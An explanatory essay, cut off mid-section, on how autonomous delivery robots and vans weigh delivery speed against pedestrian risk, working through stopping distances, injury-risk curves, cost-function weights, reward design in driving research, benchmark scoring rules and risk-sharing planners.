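# How Autonomous Delivery Vehicles Weigh Completing a Delivery Against Pedestrian Safety

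## Where delivery and pedestrian safety pull apart

An autonomous delivery vehicle carries parcels, groceries or meals along streets and sidewalks without a human driver. Its path, speed and stops are controlled by an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that does all the driving within set conditions. The company operating the vehicle wants the goods to reach the address intact and on time, but pedestrians use much of the same space. The vehicle's speed around pedestrians, the gaps it accepts and the places it stops all involve a tradeoff between progress on the delivery and risk to pedestrians. The engineers who write the software have to decide in advance how to make that tradeoff, even if they never write it down explicitly.

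### Sidewalk robots and delivery vans

A sidewalk robot, which many US laws call a personal delivery device, is a small, slow machine that uses sidewalks and crossings. The model that Starship Technologies, an Estonian company, runs in Milton Keynes and elsewhere has six wheels, is about the size of a beer cooler, weighs 35 kg and has a top speed of 6 km/h, according to Hindustan Times' *Robots could soon be delivering your pizza*. That speed is a brisk walking pace. The company had 127 robots in 2018 and 2,414 in 2025. In June 2026 it reported more than 3,000, at more than 300 locations in eight countries (Starship Technologies, 2026). Coco Robotics, a Californian competitor that has just started work in London, has built more than 1,000, according to *Coco appoints Tyred as UK partner for delivery robot fleet operations* (Musa, 2026).

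Here, a delivery van means a driverless goods vehicle that uses the road. Neolix, a Beijing company, runs many of the vans in the Chinese port of Qingdao. They are metal boxes with no cab, roughly half the size of an ordinary car. They carry one tonne, have six cubic metres of cargo space and reach 45 km/h, according to Xinhua's *Unmanned vehicle delivery expands across China*. The larger Z10, made by the Chinese company Zelos, carries 1,500 kg and reaches 55 km/h, according to *ALS Launches Level 4 Autonomous, RoboVan; Starts Six-Month Trial At Cyberjaya* (2026), which covers a Malaysian company's trial of Zelos technology on public roads.

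Neolix had deployed a little over 10,000 vans by September 2025. By October 2026 it claimed more than 30,000 in over 320 cities, according to *Driver shortages shape Neolix's autonomous push into overseas delivery markets* (Browning, 2026). All these counts come from the companies and aren't directly comparable, since Coco counts robots built, while Neolix counts vans in operation. But Neolix alone appears to have about ten times as many vans on the road as Starship has robots on the sidewalk, so the heavier, faster machines are also more common.

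The two kinds have begun to overlap. Jones (2026) reported in *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets* that Coco's newest robot, the Coco 2, can use streets and bike lanes where the law allows, traveling there at up to 13 mph (21 km/h). When Coco Robotics (2026) announced the model in February, it claimed that the new routes cut delivery times by up to half. In July, its announcement of the robot's arrival in Washington, D.C., instead emphasized low speeds and yielding to pedestrians (Coco Robotics, 2026). The two announcements are consistent, since a robot can go quickly in a bike lane and slowly on a sidewalk. But the company is offering merchants fast delivery and a city cautious driving, and the same software has to provide both.

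### How the vehicle drives

The ADS runs a loop many times a second. Coco describes the usual steps in its own system: the robot perceives its surroundings, anticipates movement, plans, and carries out the plan.

A delivery vehicle first uses cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to detect what is around it. Software turns the sensor data into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a best guess at what it is. The Malaysian company claims that its van can detect obstacles more than 100 m away. NDTV's *How China's Delivery Robots Are Learning To Tackle Night Shifts* explains that cameras work less well in the dark, and that headlight glare and wet, reflective surfaces can confuse lidar. Detection already involves some of the trade-off between delivery and safety. If the software treats every faint signal as a possible person, the van brakes for plastic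 bags and arrives late, but requiring strong evidence means that it will sometimes recognise a person too late.

The vehicle then predicts where each object could be over the next few seconds. A woman holding a phone at the kerb may stand still or walk into the road. A good prediction gives each possibility a probability.

The planner, the part of the ADS that chooses the vehicle's next path and speed, uses these predictions to compare trajectories, which are candidate paths with a speed at each point. The vehicle might pass the woman at full speed in one trajectory, slow down and move over in another, and stop in a third. Many planners compare them using a cost function, a formula that gives each trajectory a number, with lower numbers being better. If the woman has a two per cent chance of stepping out, this comparison determines how much delay that risk justifies.

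Control turns the chosen trajectory into steering, motor and brake commands, and corrects for any departure from the plan, such as on a wet road. The vehicle then takes new sensor readings and the loop repeats. A trajectory may cover several seconds, but the vehicle usually follows only the first fraction of a second before a new one replaces it.

Two further parts sit outside the loop. One is a remote operator, who watches, advises or drives the vehicle from elsewhere. Kamil (2026) reported in *Pos Malaysia Launches Proof-Of-Concept For Autonomous Logistics Vehicles* that, in a Malaysian postal trial of the Z10, the van streams all its sensor data to a web page and a control team can step in during an emergency. Such a team can do little when somebody steps out a few metres ahead, because the crash is over before a person at a screen has understood what was happening. It can help with slower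 decisions, such as whether to edge round a blocked lane.

The alerts on the operator's screen also matter. According to NDTV, Neolix's detection system flags 17 categories of risk, including unexplained stops, departures from the route and missing cargo. A stopped van may have broken down or be blocking the road, so there is good reason to flag it. But it may also be waiting for someone to cross, and an operator who treats every long stop as a fault will tend to get it moving again.

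The other outside part is the dispatch system, which matches vehicles to orders and so sets the mission. Wasson's *DHL transitions Zelostech autonomous vehicles to live Singapore hub ops* reports that staff at a DHL logistics campus in Singapore load a Zelos vehicle and send it off with a phone app, and that each vehicle averages 40 trips and 28 km a day. That is 700 m a trip. Dispatch doesn't control the brakes, but it determines which streets a vehicle uses, at what hour, how many other vehicles are there and how much time it has to spare. It can create a conflict with pedestrians before any vehicle has made a driving error. In 2026 a crowd of Coco robots blocked a Chicago sidewalk as they left their station for the day. The company said a deployment error had made several of them reroute at once, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment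 error'* (2026).

Companies are open about the commercial pressure to keep robots moving. Serve Robotics, a US operator of sidewalk robots, told investors that in the third quarter of 2026 its robots were 13% faster and completed 99.9% of deliveries, according to Benzinga's *Serve Robotics Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). The business measures itself by these figures, and a planner that waits longer for pedestrians makes at least the speed figure worse. Neither figure is evidence of danger, and the robots may have gained all of that speed on empty sidewalks.

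### Rare emergencies and everyday conflicts

Much of the popular debate about the ethics of driverless vehicles concerns an emergency in which the vehicle can't avoid hitting someone and can only choose whom. The case comes from the trolley problem, a thought experiment about diverting a runaway tram from several people onto one. A delivery van could face such a choice, but only in the unusual event that people are too close for it to stop, it has more than one possible path, and its sensors can detect who is on each path in a fraction of a second. In most emergencies, a vehicle can brake hard in a straight line and do little else that is useful.

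Everyday conflicts are much less dramatic than emergencies, but they may matter more, for two reasons. First, a vehicle meets them on nearly every trip, so in a fleet that shares the same software, a slightly bolder setting adds a little risk to a very large number of encounters. Second, whether an emergency arises at all depends largely on how the vehicle was already driving.

Delivery and pedestrian safety conflict most clearly over how fast a van should pass parked cars. Even with a sensor range of 100 m, the van can't detect a person hidden between two parked cars until the last moment. It can only reduce the risk by slowing down, which delays the delivery even though there is probably no one there.

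At a crossing, the issue is who goes first. A pedestrian who hesitates at the kerb may be waiting for the van while the van waits for the pedestrian. The van can usually get through by creeping forward, because most people step back from a moving vehicle. Neolix vans already do something like this indoors. According to NDTV, eight of them carried parcels through a busy Shenzhen transit station one September night, weaving between commuters and blaring warnings. People presumably got out of the way, and part of the dispute is whether they should have had to.

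Reversing happens at the end of the trip, which Neolix's founder, Yu Enyuan, regards as the real engineering problem. The vehicle has to deal with loading docks, unmarked spots behind warehouses, and entrances that aren't on any map. Backing out is often the quickest way to leave such a place, but it is also the most likely to bring the vehicle close to someone working behind it. The van could stop on the street instead, but the customer would have to walk further, making the service somewhat less convenient.

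Stopping has its own risks. A robot that halts on a narrow sidewalk to let one person by may block the next, and someone in a wheelchair may then have to go into the road. Stopping can also be risky when the robot fails. Engineers call the stable state that a vehicle tries to reach when it cannot or should not continue the minimal risk condition. This is usually a stop, but a sidewalk robot halfway across a street is safer if it keeps moving, so a rule that always treated stopping as the cautious choice would be wrong there. Hindustan Times reports that Starship has fitted a simple back-up computer whose only purpose is to get a failed robot to the other side.

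### What fifteen kilometres an hour buys

The parked-car case is simple enough to work through. A vehicle travelling at speed v covers some ground before its brakes act, and more while they do:

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

Here t is the reaction time and a is the braking rate. The distances below are for a van that reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², which is firm braking on a dry road. Both values are assumptions for illustration, and every distance would be longer on a wet road.

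At 45 km/h (12.5 m/s), the van travels 6.25 m before the brakes act and 13 m while braking, about 19 m in all. At 30 km/h (8.3 m/s), it stops in about 10 m. If a person steps out from between parked cars 12 m ahead, the van stops about two metres short of them at 30 km/h. At 45 km/h, it has less than six metres left when its brakes act, and it hits the person at about 34 km/h.

How bad is that? Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, estimated the risk from 202 US crashes in which the front of a car, SUV or pickup struck someone aged 16 or over. Crash databases hold too many severe cases, so they reweighted theirs to match national figures, and then fitted a curve for each level of injury. For a pedestrian of average age and a vehicle of average front height, their formula for a serious or fatal injury comes to

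risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = −0.460 + 0.091 × (s − 42.79)

where s is the impact speed in km/h. At 34 km/h this gives about 22%. The companion formulas give about 49% for an injury that is at least moderate and 1.3% for death. In IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024), a summary from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which funded the study, a broken bone or a concussion is an example of a moderate injury, and a bone that protrudes through the skin an example of a serious one.

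The table repeats the calculation for people who step out nearer to the van or further away.

| Distance at which the person steps out | Impact speed, van at 45 km/h | Risk of serious or fatal injury | Impact speed, van at 30 km/h | Risk of serious or fatal injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 45 km/h | 44% | 28 km/h | 14% |
| 8 m | 42 km/h | 37% | 17 km/h | 6% |
| 12 m | 34 km/h | 22% | stops in time | none |
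| 16 m | 23 km/h | 9% | stops in time | none |
| 20 m | stops in time | none | stops in time | none |

If a person steps out five metres ahead, the faster van hits them before it starts to brake. The slower van also hits them, but the risk of serious injury is about a third as high. A Z10 at its top speed of 55 km/h would need 27 m to stop. If a person stepped out 12 m ahead, it would hit them at about 48 km/h. Monfort and Mueller estimate that a pedestrian hit at 49 km/h has a 50% chance of serious injury. They also note that road-safety researchers commonly call an impact speed safe if the risk of serious injury is no more than 10%, a level reached at 24 km/h in their data.

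These percentages are only rough estimates for delivery vans, because the crashes involved passenger vehicles, whereas many of the vans are boxes with no bonnet, and front shape affects injury risk. With a front as high as a typical pickup's, the 34 km/h impact carries a serious-injury risk of about 32% and a risk of death near 4%, although the sample was small and the effect of height on deaths was not statistically significant. For a 75-year-old, the formula gives a serious-injury risk of about 42% at average front height. The sample contained no children under 16, who are among the people most easily hidden by a parked car. A small van is not necessarily less dangerous than a large one, since any road vehicle far outweighs a person, and IIHS gives weight little importance for that reason. The curve is of little use for a 35 kg sidewalk robot, which weighs less than most adults and, with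 the same reaction time and braking as the van, would stop from 6 km/h in about a metre. The robot's dangers are more likely to be trips, falls and people stepping off the kerb to get past.

At the lower speed, the van takes 12 seconds to cover 100 m instead of 8. Four seconds hardly matters to a customer, but the delays add up for an operator. Over the 28 km that a DHL vehicle covers in a day, holding 30 km/h instead of 45 would add about 19 minutes of driving. On almost every pass nobody steps out, so the company records the delay but not the safety benefit.

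Both vans in the example brake as hard as they can. They differ only in the speed each planner chose some seconds earlier, when the street looked empty. There are three main views on how the vehicle should make that choice. The first is to combine risk and delay into a single score and have the planner take the trajectory with the best total. The second is to rank people's safety strictly above the delivery, so that no saving of time can make up for added danger to them. The third is to have the vehicle drive by stated assumptions about how others will reasonably behave, and keep a distance and speed that would let it avoid causing a crash as long as those assumptions hold.

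## Weighing risk and delay in one score

A van passing parked cars is safer at 30 km/h than at 45, safer again at 10, and safest if it stays in the depot. Sending it out means accepting some risk to pedestrians in exchange for some progress. People who favour a single score argue that, since every fleet makes this exchange, engineers should write down how much risk they accept for how much progress, so that others can inspect the figure and object to it. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, make a similar point about speed limits and rules on following distance, which balance risk against traffic flow without stating how. They also warn of the "freezing robot problem", in which a machine that refuses any risk of collision can't find an acceptable path and so doesn't move.

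A single rate for trading delay against risk also makes a fleet's caution more consistent. Suppose its settings cause 1,000 hours of delay for each death they prevent on shopping streets, and 100,000 hours on industrial estates. Moving some of the caution from the estates to the shopping streets would save more lives for the same total delay. Applying one rate everywhere removes such mismatches, which separate rules of thumb generally leave in place because nobody has compared the rules.

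### What goes into the score

A simple cost function for a trajectory has four terms:

cost = w₁ × Σ(p × h) + w₂ × delay + w₃ × discomfort + w₄ × rule-breaking

Here p is the probability of hitting a particular person, h is the severity of the injury if that happens, and the sum runs over everyone nearby. Delay is the time lost compared with the fastest available trajectory. Discomfort usually means hard braking and sharp turning, which still matter with no passengers aboard because they can spill food. Rule-breaking might be the number of seconds spent over a lane line. Each weight w is a multiplier that sets how much a concern counts.

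Doubling all four weights doesn't change which trajectory scores lowest, so only the ratios between the weights matter. If h is 1 for a death and the vehicle measures delay in seconds, w₁/w₂ is the number of seconds of delay that the planner will accept to prevent one expected death. Every planner with these two terms has such a ratio, even if no one has calculated it.

### The price of four seconds

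One way to choose the ratio is to express everything in money, as *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) suggests. Governments put a figure on small changes in the risk of death, called the value of a statistical life. If 100,000 people would each pay $116 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of being killed, together they would pay $11.6 million to prevent one death on average. Knox and colleagues give $11.6 million as the US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020. If we assume that an hour of delay costs $30, one death is equivalent to about 387,000 hours of delay, or 44 years. In a cost function that gives each second of delay a weight of 1, a death would need a weight of about 1.4 billion.

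Slowing from 45 to 30 km/h past 100 m of parked cars costs the van four seconds, which is 3.3 cents at $30 an hour. Let q be the chance that somebody steps out during the pass, at a distance where the faster van would hit them and the slower one would stop. Suppose that an impact has a 5% chance of killing them. Slowing down is then worthwhile if

q × 0.05 × $11,600,000 > $0.033

which means that q has to be more than about 1 in 17 million. The 5% is fairly pessimistic. The formula used earlier for a person who steps out 12 m ahead gives a 1.3% risk of death, and with that figure the threshold is about 1 in 4.5 million. On the other hand, the sum ignores every injury short of death, and counting those would make slowing worthwhile at even smaller probabilities.

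A rate of 1 in 17 million is too low to measure from one van, but a large company could measure it across its fleet. If 30,000 vans each drove 28 km a day past parked cars, they would cover 8.4 million 100-metre stretches a day, and the threshold would be one pedestrian stepping out every two days across the fleet. The delay would cost about $280,000 a day.

At these values, a visible person weighs heavily in the decision. The woman with the phone has a two per cent chance of stepping off the kerb. If the van would certainly hit her when she did, the expected loss is $11,600, enough to justify 387 hours of delay. A planner that used the official value and had good predictions would therefore slow down for her every time. The exchange rate between risk and delay affects what the van does only when the probability of harm is tiny.

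The result changes if the operator counts only its own costs. In the example, a collision has an expected loss of $580,000, most of which falls on the person hit and their family. The operator pays some of it through compensation and insurance, along with repairs and lost business. The smaller amounts in this table are invented to show the effect.

| Cost that the planner counts for each collision | Chance of a step-out above which slowing pays |
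|---|---|
| $580,000 (the full expected loss of life) | 1 in 17 million |
| $100,000 | 1 in 3 million |
| $10,000 | 1 in 300,000 |

On a street where a pedestrian steps out once in every million passes, a van slows down if its planner counts the full loss from hitting them, but not if it counts only $10,000. A company using the $10,000 figure could still truthfully tell a regulator that its planner weighs pedestrian risk against delay. Knox and colleagues propose a score that avoids this problem by counting gains and losses to all stakeholders, but an operator has no obvious commercial reason to adopt it.

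The full figure is open to a different objection. The value of a statistical life is based on what people would pay to reduce small risks, and in the simplest case the person who pays also gets the safety. With a delivery van, the company and the customer save the four seconds while the pedestrian bears the risk. Speed limits also let drivers save time at some risk to people on foot, as a supporter of the single score can point out, but elected bodies usually set those limits, whereas a company sets a planner's weights.

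### Weights set by trial and error

Few engineers derive their weights from a price. In *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022) write that the weights are usually adjusted by hand or fitted to data. They regard the resulting scores as hard to interpret and unintuitive to tune. An engineer who sees the van brake too often in tests might lower w₁ a little and test again, without working out what price the new weight implies for a death.

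The best evidence of how badly a single score can weigh risk and delay comes from reinforcement learning, in which software drives in a simulator and adjusts its behaviour to collect more points, called rewards. A reward is a penalty with the sign reversed. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that trained driving software this way and studied ten of them closely, mostly by writing to their authors. The eight teams that explained how they had arrived at their rewards had all chosen a weighted sum, then adjusted it by trial and error until the vehicle drove acceptably.

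Knox and colleagues proposed eight checks for rewards. One compares a vehicle that drives normally until it crashes halfway to its destination with a vehicle that stays parked. Nearly everyone would prefer the vehicle to stay parked, but in seven of the nine papers where the researchers could make the comparison, the vehicle that crashed earned a higher reward.

The penalty for a collision can easily be set too low. Suppose a vehicle earns one point for each per cent of the route it completes and loses 40 points for a collision. Crashing halfway earns 10 points and staying parked earns none. Raising the penalty to 150 points ranks staying parked above crashing, but the reward is still badly designed. A completed trip earns 100 points and a crash halfway loses 100, so a vehicle that crashes halfway on every second trip averages zero points, the same as one that never leaves.

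For a second check, Knox and colleagues used this break-even point to calculate how many kilometres a vehicle would have to average per crash before driving scored better than staying parked. In the invented example, with trips of 700 m, that distance is about one kilometre. Raising it to a million kilometres would require a penalty of about 143 million points.

Knox and colleagues roughly estimated the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. Even the strictest of the nine published rewards would have allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes. One of the nine came from a paper about a racing game, which they say shouldn't be judged by real-world standards.

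They also found that at least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes will sometimes discourage a vehicle from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. A score that measured only the outcomes that matter, such as crashes and arrivals, would be better, but vehicles learn more slowly from these because they are much rarer than lane changes.

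One reasonable defence of the low penalties is that a system crashes constantly when it starts training, and if it loses 143 million points for each crash, it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, and suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. The papers they reviewed were academic research, so they aren't evidence about the weights in any delivery van now in service. But they show that competent engineers can publish a score with an absurdly low penalty for harm and not notice, because the vehicle looks fine in the tests they run.

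### What the benchmarks reward

Researchers compare planners on public benchmarks, and these also need a formula that combines safety with progress. CARLA, a driving simulator with a public leaderboard, multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the current version, the factor is

penalty factor = 1 / (1 + Σ(coefficient × number of infractions))

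The coefficient is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting another vehicle and 0.4 for running a red light. A vehicle that drives much more slowly than nearby traffic also incurs a coefficient of up to 0.4 for each quarter of the route it completes. The scores below follow from these rules.

| What the vehicle does on the route | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Finishes with no infractions | 100 |
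| Hits one pedestrian and finishes | 50 |
| Stops for good at 40% of the route, with no infractions | 40 |
| Finishes without hitting anyone, with the full penalty for slowness at all four checks | 38 |
| Hits two pedestrians and finishes | 33 |

Under this formula, hitting a pedestrian and finishing the route scores higher than stopping without an infraction anywhere in the first half. Even late in the route, the formula can favor taking a large risk. A vehicle that has completed 90% of the route without an infraction scores 90 points if it stops. If it continues, it scores 100 if all goes well and 50 if it hits someone, so continuing has the higher expected score as long as the chance of hitting someone is below one in five.

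The older formula in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* multiplied the penalties for each infraction together, so they compounded. Entrants discovered that they could score higher by ending a route early than by finishing it. CARLA considered this contrary to the spirit of the leaderboard and changed the formula in March 2025 to prevent it. This was a sensible response to entrants who were timing their stops to maximise their scores. But the scoring software treats a vehicle that stops because it can't continue safely the same way, so the new formula makes that choice less attractive too.

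NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recordings of real driving, is much stricter about any one collision. *NAVSIM* (2024) describes a test in which the planner sees a recorded street scene and commits itself to a four-second trajectory. The score is

score = collision × road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

Each part of the score ranges from 0 to 1. If the vehicle hits a pedestrian and is at fault, the collision part is 0, which makes the whole score 0 regardless of progress. A vehicle that brakes smoothly to a halt gets 0 for progress but can get full marks for time to collision and comfort, for a total of 7/12. Within a scene, stopping safely therefore always scores higher than an at-fault collision with a pedestrian.

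Averaging scores over scenes again lets progress offset collisions. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026), which still uses both versions of the benchmark, reports that the standard test has 12,146 scenes. Hitting a pedestrian in one scene lowers the average by at most 1/12,146. Making one percentage point more progress in every scene, with nothing else changed, raises the average by about 0.0042, enough to offset hitting someone in about 50 scenes. Nobody set this rate on purpose, and researchers can avoid it by reporting collisions separately from the average.

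The recordings also limit what the benchmark can detect. If nobody stepped out in front of the original driver, nobody steps out in the test, and a planner that passes parked cars at 45 km/h scores better on progress than one that slows to 30. The 2025 version, described in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025), adds penalties for running traffic lights and driving in the wrong direction, and its simulated cars now react to the vehicle. Its pedestrians still follow their recorded paths and never hesitate at the kerb or jump back in response to the vehicle, so the benchmark can't measure how a planner works out who goes first.

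These formulas can also be used to train planners. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* trains its network on alternative trajectories and their scores as well as on what the human driver did. A weight chosen to rank competition entries can therefore affect how a planner learns to drive.

### Copying human drivers

The alternative to writing down a score is to train a neural network on recordings of people driving. In an end-to-end system, the network turns sensor data more or less directly into a path. It learns a balance between risk and delay from these recordings, so nobody has to state one.

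The best argument for this approach is that people know far more about driving than they can put into a formula. A good driver slows down when a ball rolls into the road, outside a school at the end of the day, or when a man on the corner seems to be looking for someone. An engineer would need a separate term for each of these situations and would miss most of them. The recordings contain all of them, weighted roughly as experienced drivers weigh them. Human driving also scores well on the formulas. The drivers in the NAVSIM recordings score 95 out of 100 on the difficult scenes, compared with 22 for a vehicle that holds its speed and direction.

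But the network learns people's bad habits as well as their good ones. Most drivers sometimes exceed speed limits and roll through stop signs when the road looks clear. In 2022 Tesla recalled cars with its Full Self-Driving software over rolling stops. Berk (2024), in *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?*, reports that the US road-safety regulator said the technology let some cars break local traffic laws this way. The recall shows that a regulator may reject behaviour that is common among human drivers, but it doesn't prove that imitation caused the rolling stops, because engineers can also program them deliberately.

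Some of this tolerance now appears in benchmarks. The 2025 version of NAVSIM does not penalize a planner for breaking a rule if the human driver broke the same rule in that scene. Cao and colleagues had good reason to do this, since a driver may have to cross a lane line to get past a stopped truck, and the labels in the data contain mistakes. But the exemption makes the human driver's behaviour the standard for what counts as a violation, even when the driver was just careless.

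Recordings of human driving also contain very few bad outcomes. Thousands of drivers pass parked cars at 45 km/h without incident, so a network trained to match them learns that 45 is normal there. Its training data includes almost none of the crashes that would justify driving at 30. The method has a more basic limitation for sidewalk robots, because there is no long history of people driving small machines along sidewalks for the software to copy.

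Imitating human drivers doesn't remove the need for someone to choose the balance between safety and speed, either. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, the chief technology officer of Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, told Berk that this trade-off affects "99% of the moral questions" about these vehicles. His company can adjust its software to drive more or less aggressively, and can match the habits of drivers in a particular city. He added that being able to match them doesn't mean it should, and that regulators should decide whether they like how people drive there now. Once a company can adjust this setting, it has chosen how much risk to accept in order to save time, even if it started by copying human drivers.

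### Dividing risk among road users

A planner that simply adds up risk may put nearly all of it on one person. Geisslinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich have made the most developed attempt to address this. Their planner generates many trajectories and estimates the risk each one poses to each road user. It rules out any trajectory that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, then chooses the one with the best combined score for risk, delay and comfort. If every trajectory exceeds the maximum, it chooses by risk alone.

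Risk here is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm. They fitted the harm formula to US crash data, with separate versions for people inside vehicles and people outside them. Its main input is how much a person's speed changes in the crash, which depends on the two masses:

change in speed = (other party's mass / combined mass) × closing speed

When a 1,500 kg van hits a 75 kg person, the person's speed changes by about 95% of the closing speed. When a 35 kg sidewalk robot hits them, the change is about 32%, and the closing speed is much lower. The formula deliberately leaves out age and sex. It also leaves out property damage, so damage to a delivery vehicle's parcels adds nothing to the risk term.

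The planner then combines four principles:

risk cost = w_B × average risk + w_E × inequality + w_M × worst harm − w_B × responsibility

The average is the total risk divided by the number of people. Inequality is the average difference in risk between pairs of people. The worst-harm term is based on the most serious injury anyone could suffer, regardless of how likely it is. The last term reduces the weight given to people who created the danger themselves, for example by breaking a traffic rule, but never to zero.

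These principles can conflict. Suppose an empty van has two options near two pedestrians. The first exposes one person to a 1% risk of injury and the other to 2%, while the second exposes both to 2%. The injuries would be equally bad, and neither person has done anything wrong. If the van counts only these two people and gives the principles equal weight, the first option scores 1.5 for average risk and 1 for inequality, a total of 2.5. The second scores 2 and 0, a total of 2. The van would choose the second because its total is lower, doubling one person's risk without helping the other. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it's a standard objection to valuing equality for its own sake. The van would choose the first option if average risk had more than twice the weight of inequality, but whoever sets the weights would have to know to do this.

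Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios against a selfish version that protected only the vehicle and a standard version that ignored risk. They used equal weights and left out responsibility, because the simulated road users didn't react to the vehicle. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, their planner exposed pedestrians and cyclists to much less risk than the selfish one did, while the risk to the vehicle was similar. In the simulated crashes, the total harm to some people outside the vehicle was about the same under both planners, which they attribute partly to the small number of crashes. They showed that the planner reduces the risk it calculates, but gave much weaker evidence that it reduces injuries.

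The researchers also left it to society to decide the weights and the maximum acceptable risk. TUM, the Munich university, said in a press release that it had tested the software only in simulation and planned to try it on the road in a research vehicle. A later TUM paper, *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning*, proposes weighing risks against benefits as regulators do when they approve medicines. That would provide a basis for setting the maximum risk, although a patient usually takes a drug for their own benefit, while a pedestrian gets nothing from somebody else's delivery.

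In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) criticise the Munich planner for assessing risk only from the vehicle's point of view. Their example is a vehicle overtaking in another driver's blind spot, where the planner has the vehicle's exact intended movements but the other driver doesn't know them. They also say that the planner ignores differences in how badly each party would be hurt. That seems too strong, because its harm formula uses mass and treats pedestrians separately.

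Tolksdorf and colleagues' planner estimates how predictable its movements are to everyone else. In 683 simulated scenarios, they compared a version that balanced everybody's risks with one that considered only the vehicle's. The balanced version increased the vehicle's own risk by about 7.5 to 8.7% and reduced the risk to each of the others by 8.4 to 22.3%. It also drove more assertively when others could easily predict it, so considering other people's risk didn't always slow it down. A version that considered only other people had the worst total. However, the tests covered a T-junction, merging and a US highway, where pedestrians are not the main difficulty. The researchers also set by hand how uncertain the others were about the vehicle.

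Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, brought the Munich measure of risk into reinforcement learning. Their vehicle earns rewards for ordinary driving, subject to a limit on the total expected risk to road users. During training, the software multiplies any risk above the limit by a weight, which it raises when the risk is over the limit and lowers when the risk is under it. Engineers can therefore set the limit without having to guess the weight. Li and Okhrin also trained the software more often on rare, high-risk events, because ordinary data contains few bad outcomes. They report less risk than their baseline methods with no loss in driving performance. However, their vehicle estimated risk from the paths that pedestrians and cyclists had actually taken, with some random error added, whereas a real vehicle would have to predict those paths.

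### Whether small probabilities disappear

Critics of the single score worry that a small chance of killing someone will barely affect the total. Because the delay is certain on every pass and a death is very unlikely, adding the two together seems to guarantee that the delay will outweigh the risk.

How much a small risk of death affects the score depends on the weight given to a death. If a death has a weight of 1.4 billion and a second of delay has a weight of 1, a 1 in 17 million chance of death counts as much as about 82 seconds of delay. With a weight of 1,000 on a death, the same chance counts for less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Much of the worry about combining risk and delay in one score is therefore about bad weights, which were common in the reward functions that Knox and colleagues examined.

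An engineer can also replace the average with a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) compares four measures for driving near a pedestrian and finds that the best trajectory depends on which one the planner uses. We can see why in the example of the woman at the kerb by assigning a collision a harm of 1 and again assuming a 2% chance of one if the van keeps going.

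- The expected value is 0.02.
- The worst case is 1, and it would be 1 even if the chance were one in a billion. A van that used this measure alone would hardly ever move near people.
- Value at risk, at the 95% level, is the harm that the van stays at or below 95% of the time. This is 0, because 98% of the time nothing happens.
- Conditional value at risk averages the worst 5% of outcomes. Two of those five percentage points are collisions, so the result is 0.4.

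The critics are clearly right about value at risk, because this collision has no effect on it. Under conditional value at risk, the collision counts for twenty times its expected value.

A third reply is to set a cap, like the maximum acceptable risk in the Munich planner, that a van can't exceed to save time while a safer trajectory is available. A cap protects a particular person from a large risk but does little about tiny risks that a fleet repeats millions of times. If each van could accept a one-in-a-million chance of a collision on every pass, the fleet of 30,000 described above could have about eight collisions a day without any van exceeding its cap. A weight on expected harm covers this case because small risks add up in the total, which is a good reason to use both the cap and the weight.

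Neither method works if the probability is wrong. The Munich planner describes a person's future position with a normal distribution, a bell curve around the most likely path. A chance of 1 in 17 million lies about 5.3 standard deviations from the middle of such a curve. Engineers have very little data that far out, so the result depends almost entirely on the assumption of a bell curve. The planner also averages risk only over the road users it has detected, so an undetected person behind a parked van adds zero risk, whatever the weights. Engineers have to either add possible hidden people to the calculation, with a probability based on the street and the time of day, or use a separate rule to limit speed where the view is blocked.

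The single score works best where the fleet has enough experience to estimate the probabilities and an outsider can check how the score weighs delay against risk. Where neither is true, it may be safer not to trade a person's safety against delay at all. A single score can also rule out that trade, since large enough differences between its weights will make it reproduce a ranking of rules, under conditions that Veer and colleagues set out.

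## Ranking people strictly above the delivery

At the official US value, one death counts the same as 387,000 hours of delay. If a van saves four seconds each time it doesn't slow down, it would take about 348 million such times to save that many hours, which the fleet of 30,000 vans would reach in about six weeks. Under this score, six weeks of slightly quicker deliveries are therefore enough to offset a pedestrian's death.

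Critics object to this kind of sum, whatever price it uses. Each customer gains a few seconds while the pedestrian loses their life, and critics deny that seconds spread over millions of people could add up to outweigh that loss. They would rank people's safety strictly above the delivery, so that the planner considers the delivery only when choosing between equally safe trajectories.

A ranking also gives some protection against commercial pressure. In a system that uses weights, a manager who wants faster trips can raise the weight on delay by a tenth, and few people outside the team would notice. With a strict ranking, a faster delivery can't justify any extra risk to people unless somebody moves speed up the list, which is a much more visible change. A city official can also judge whether "don't hit people", "keep to the lane" and "arrive on time" are in the right order more easily than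 whether a weight of 1.4 billion is correct.

### How a strict ranking works

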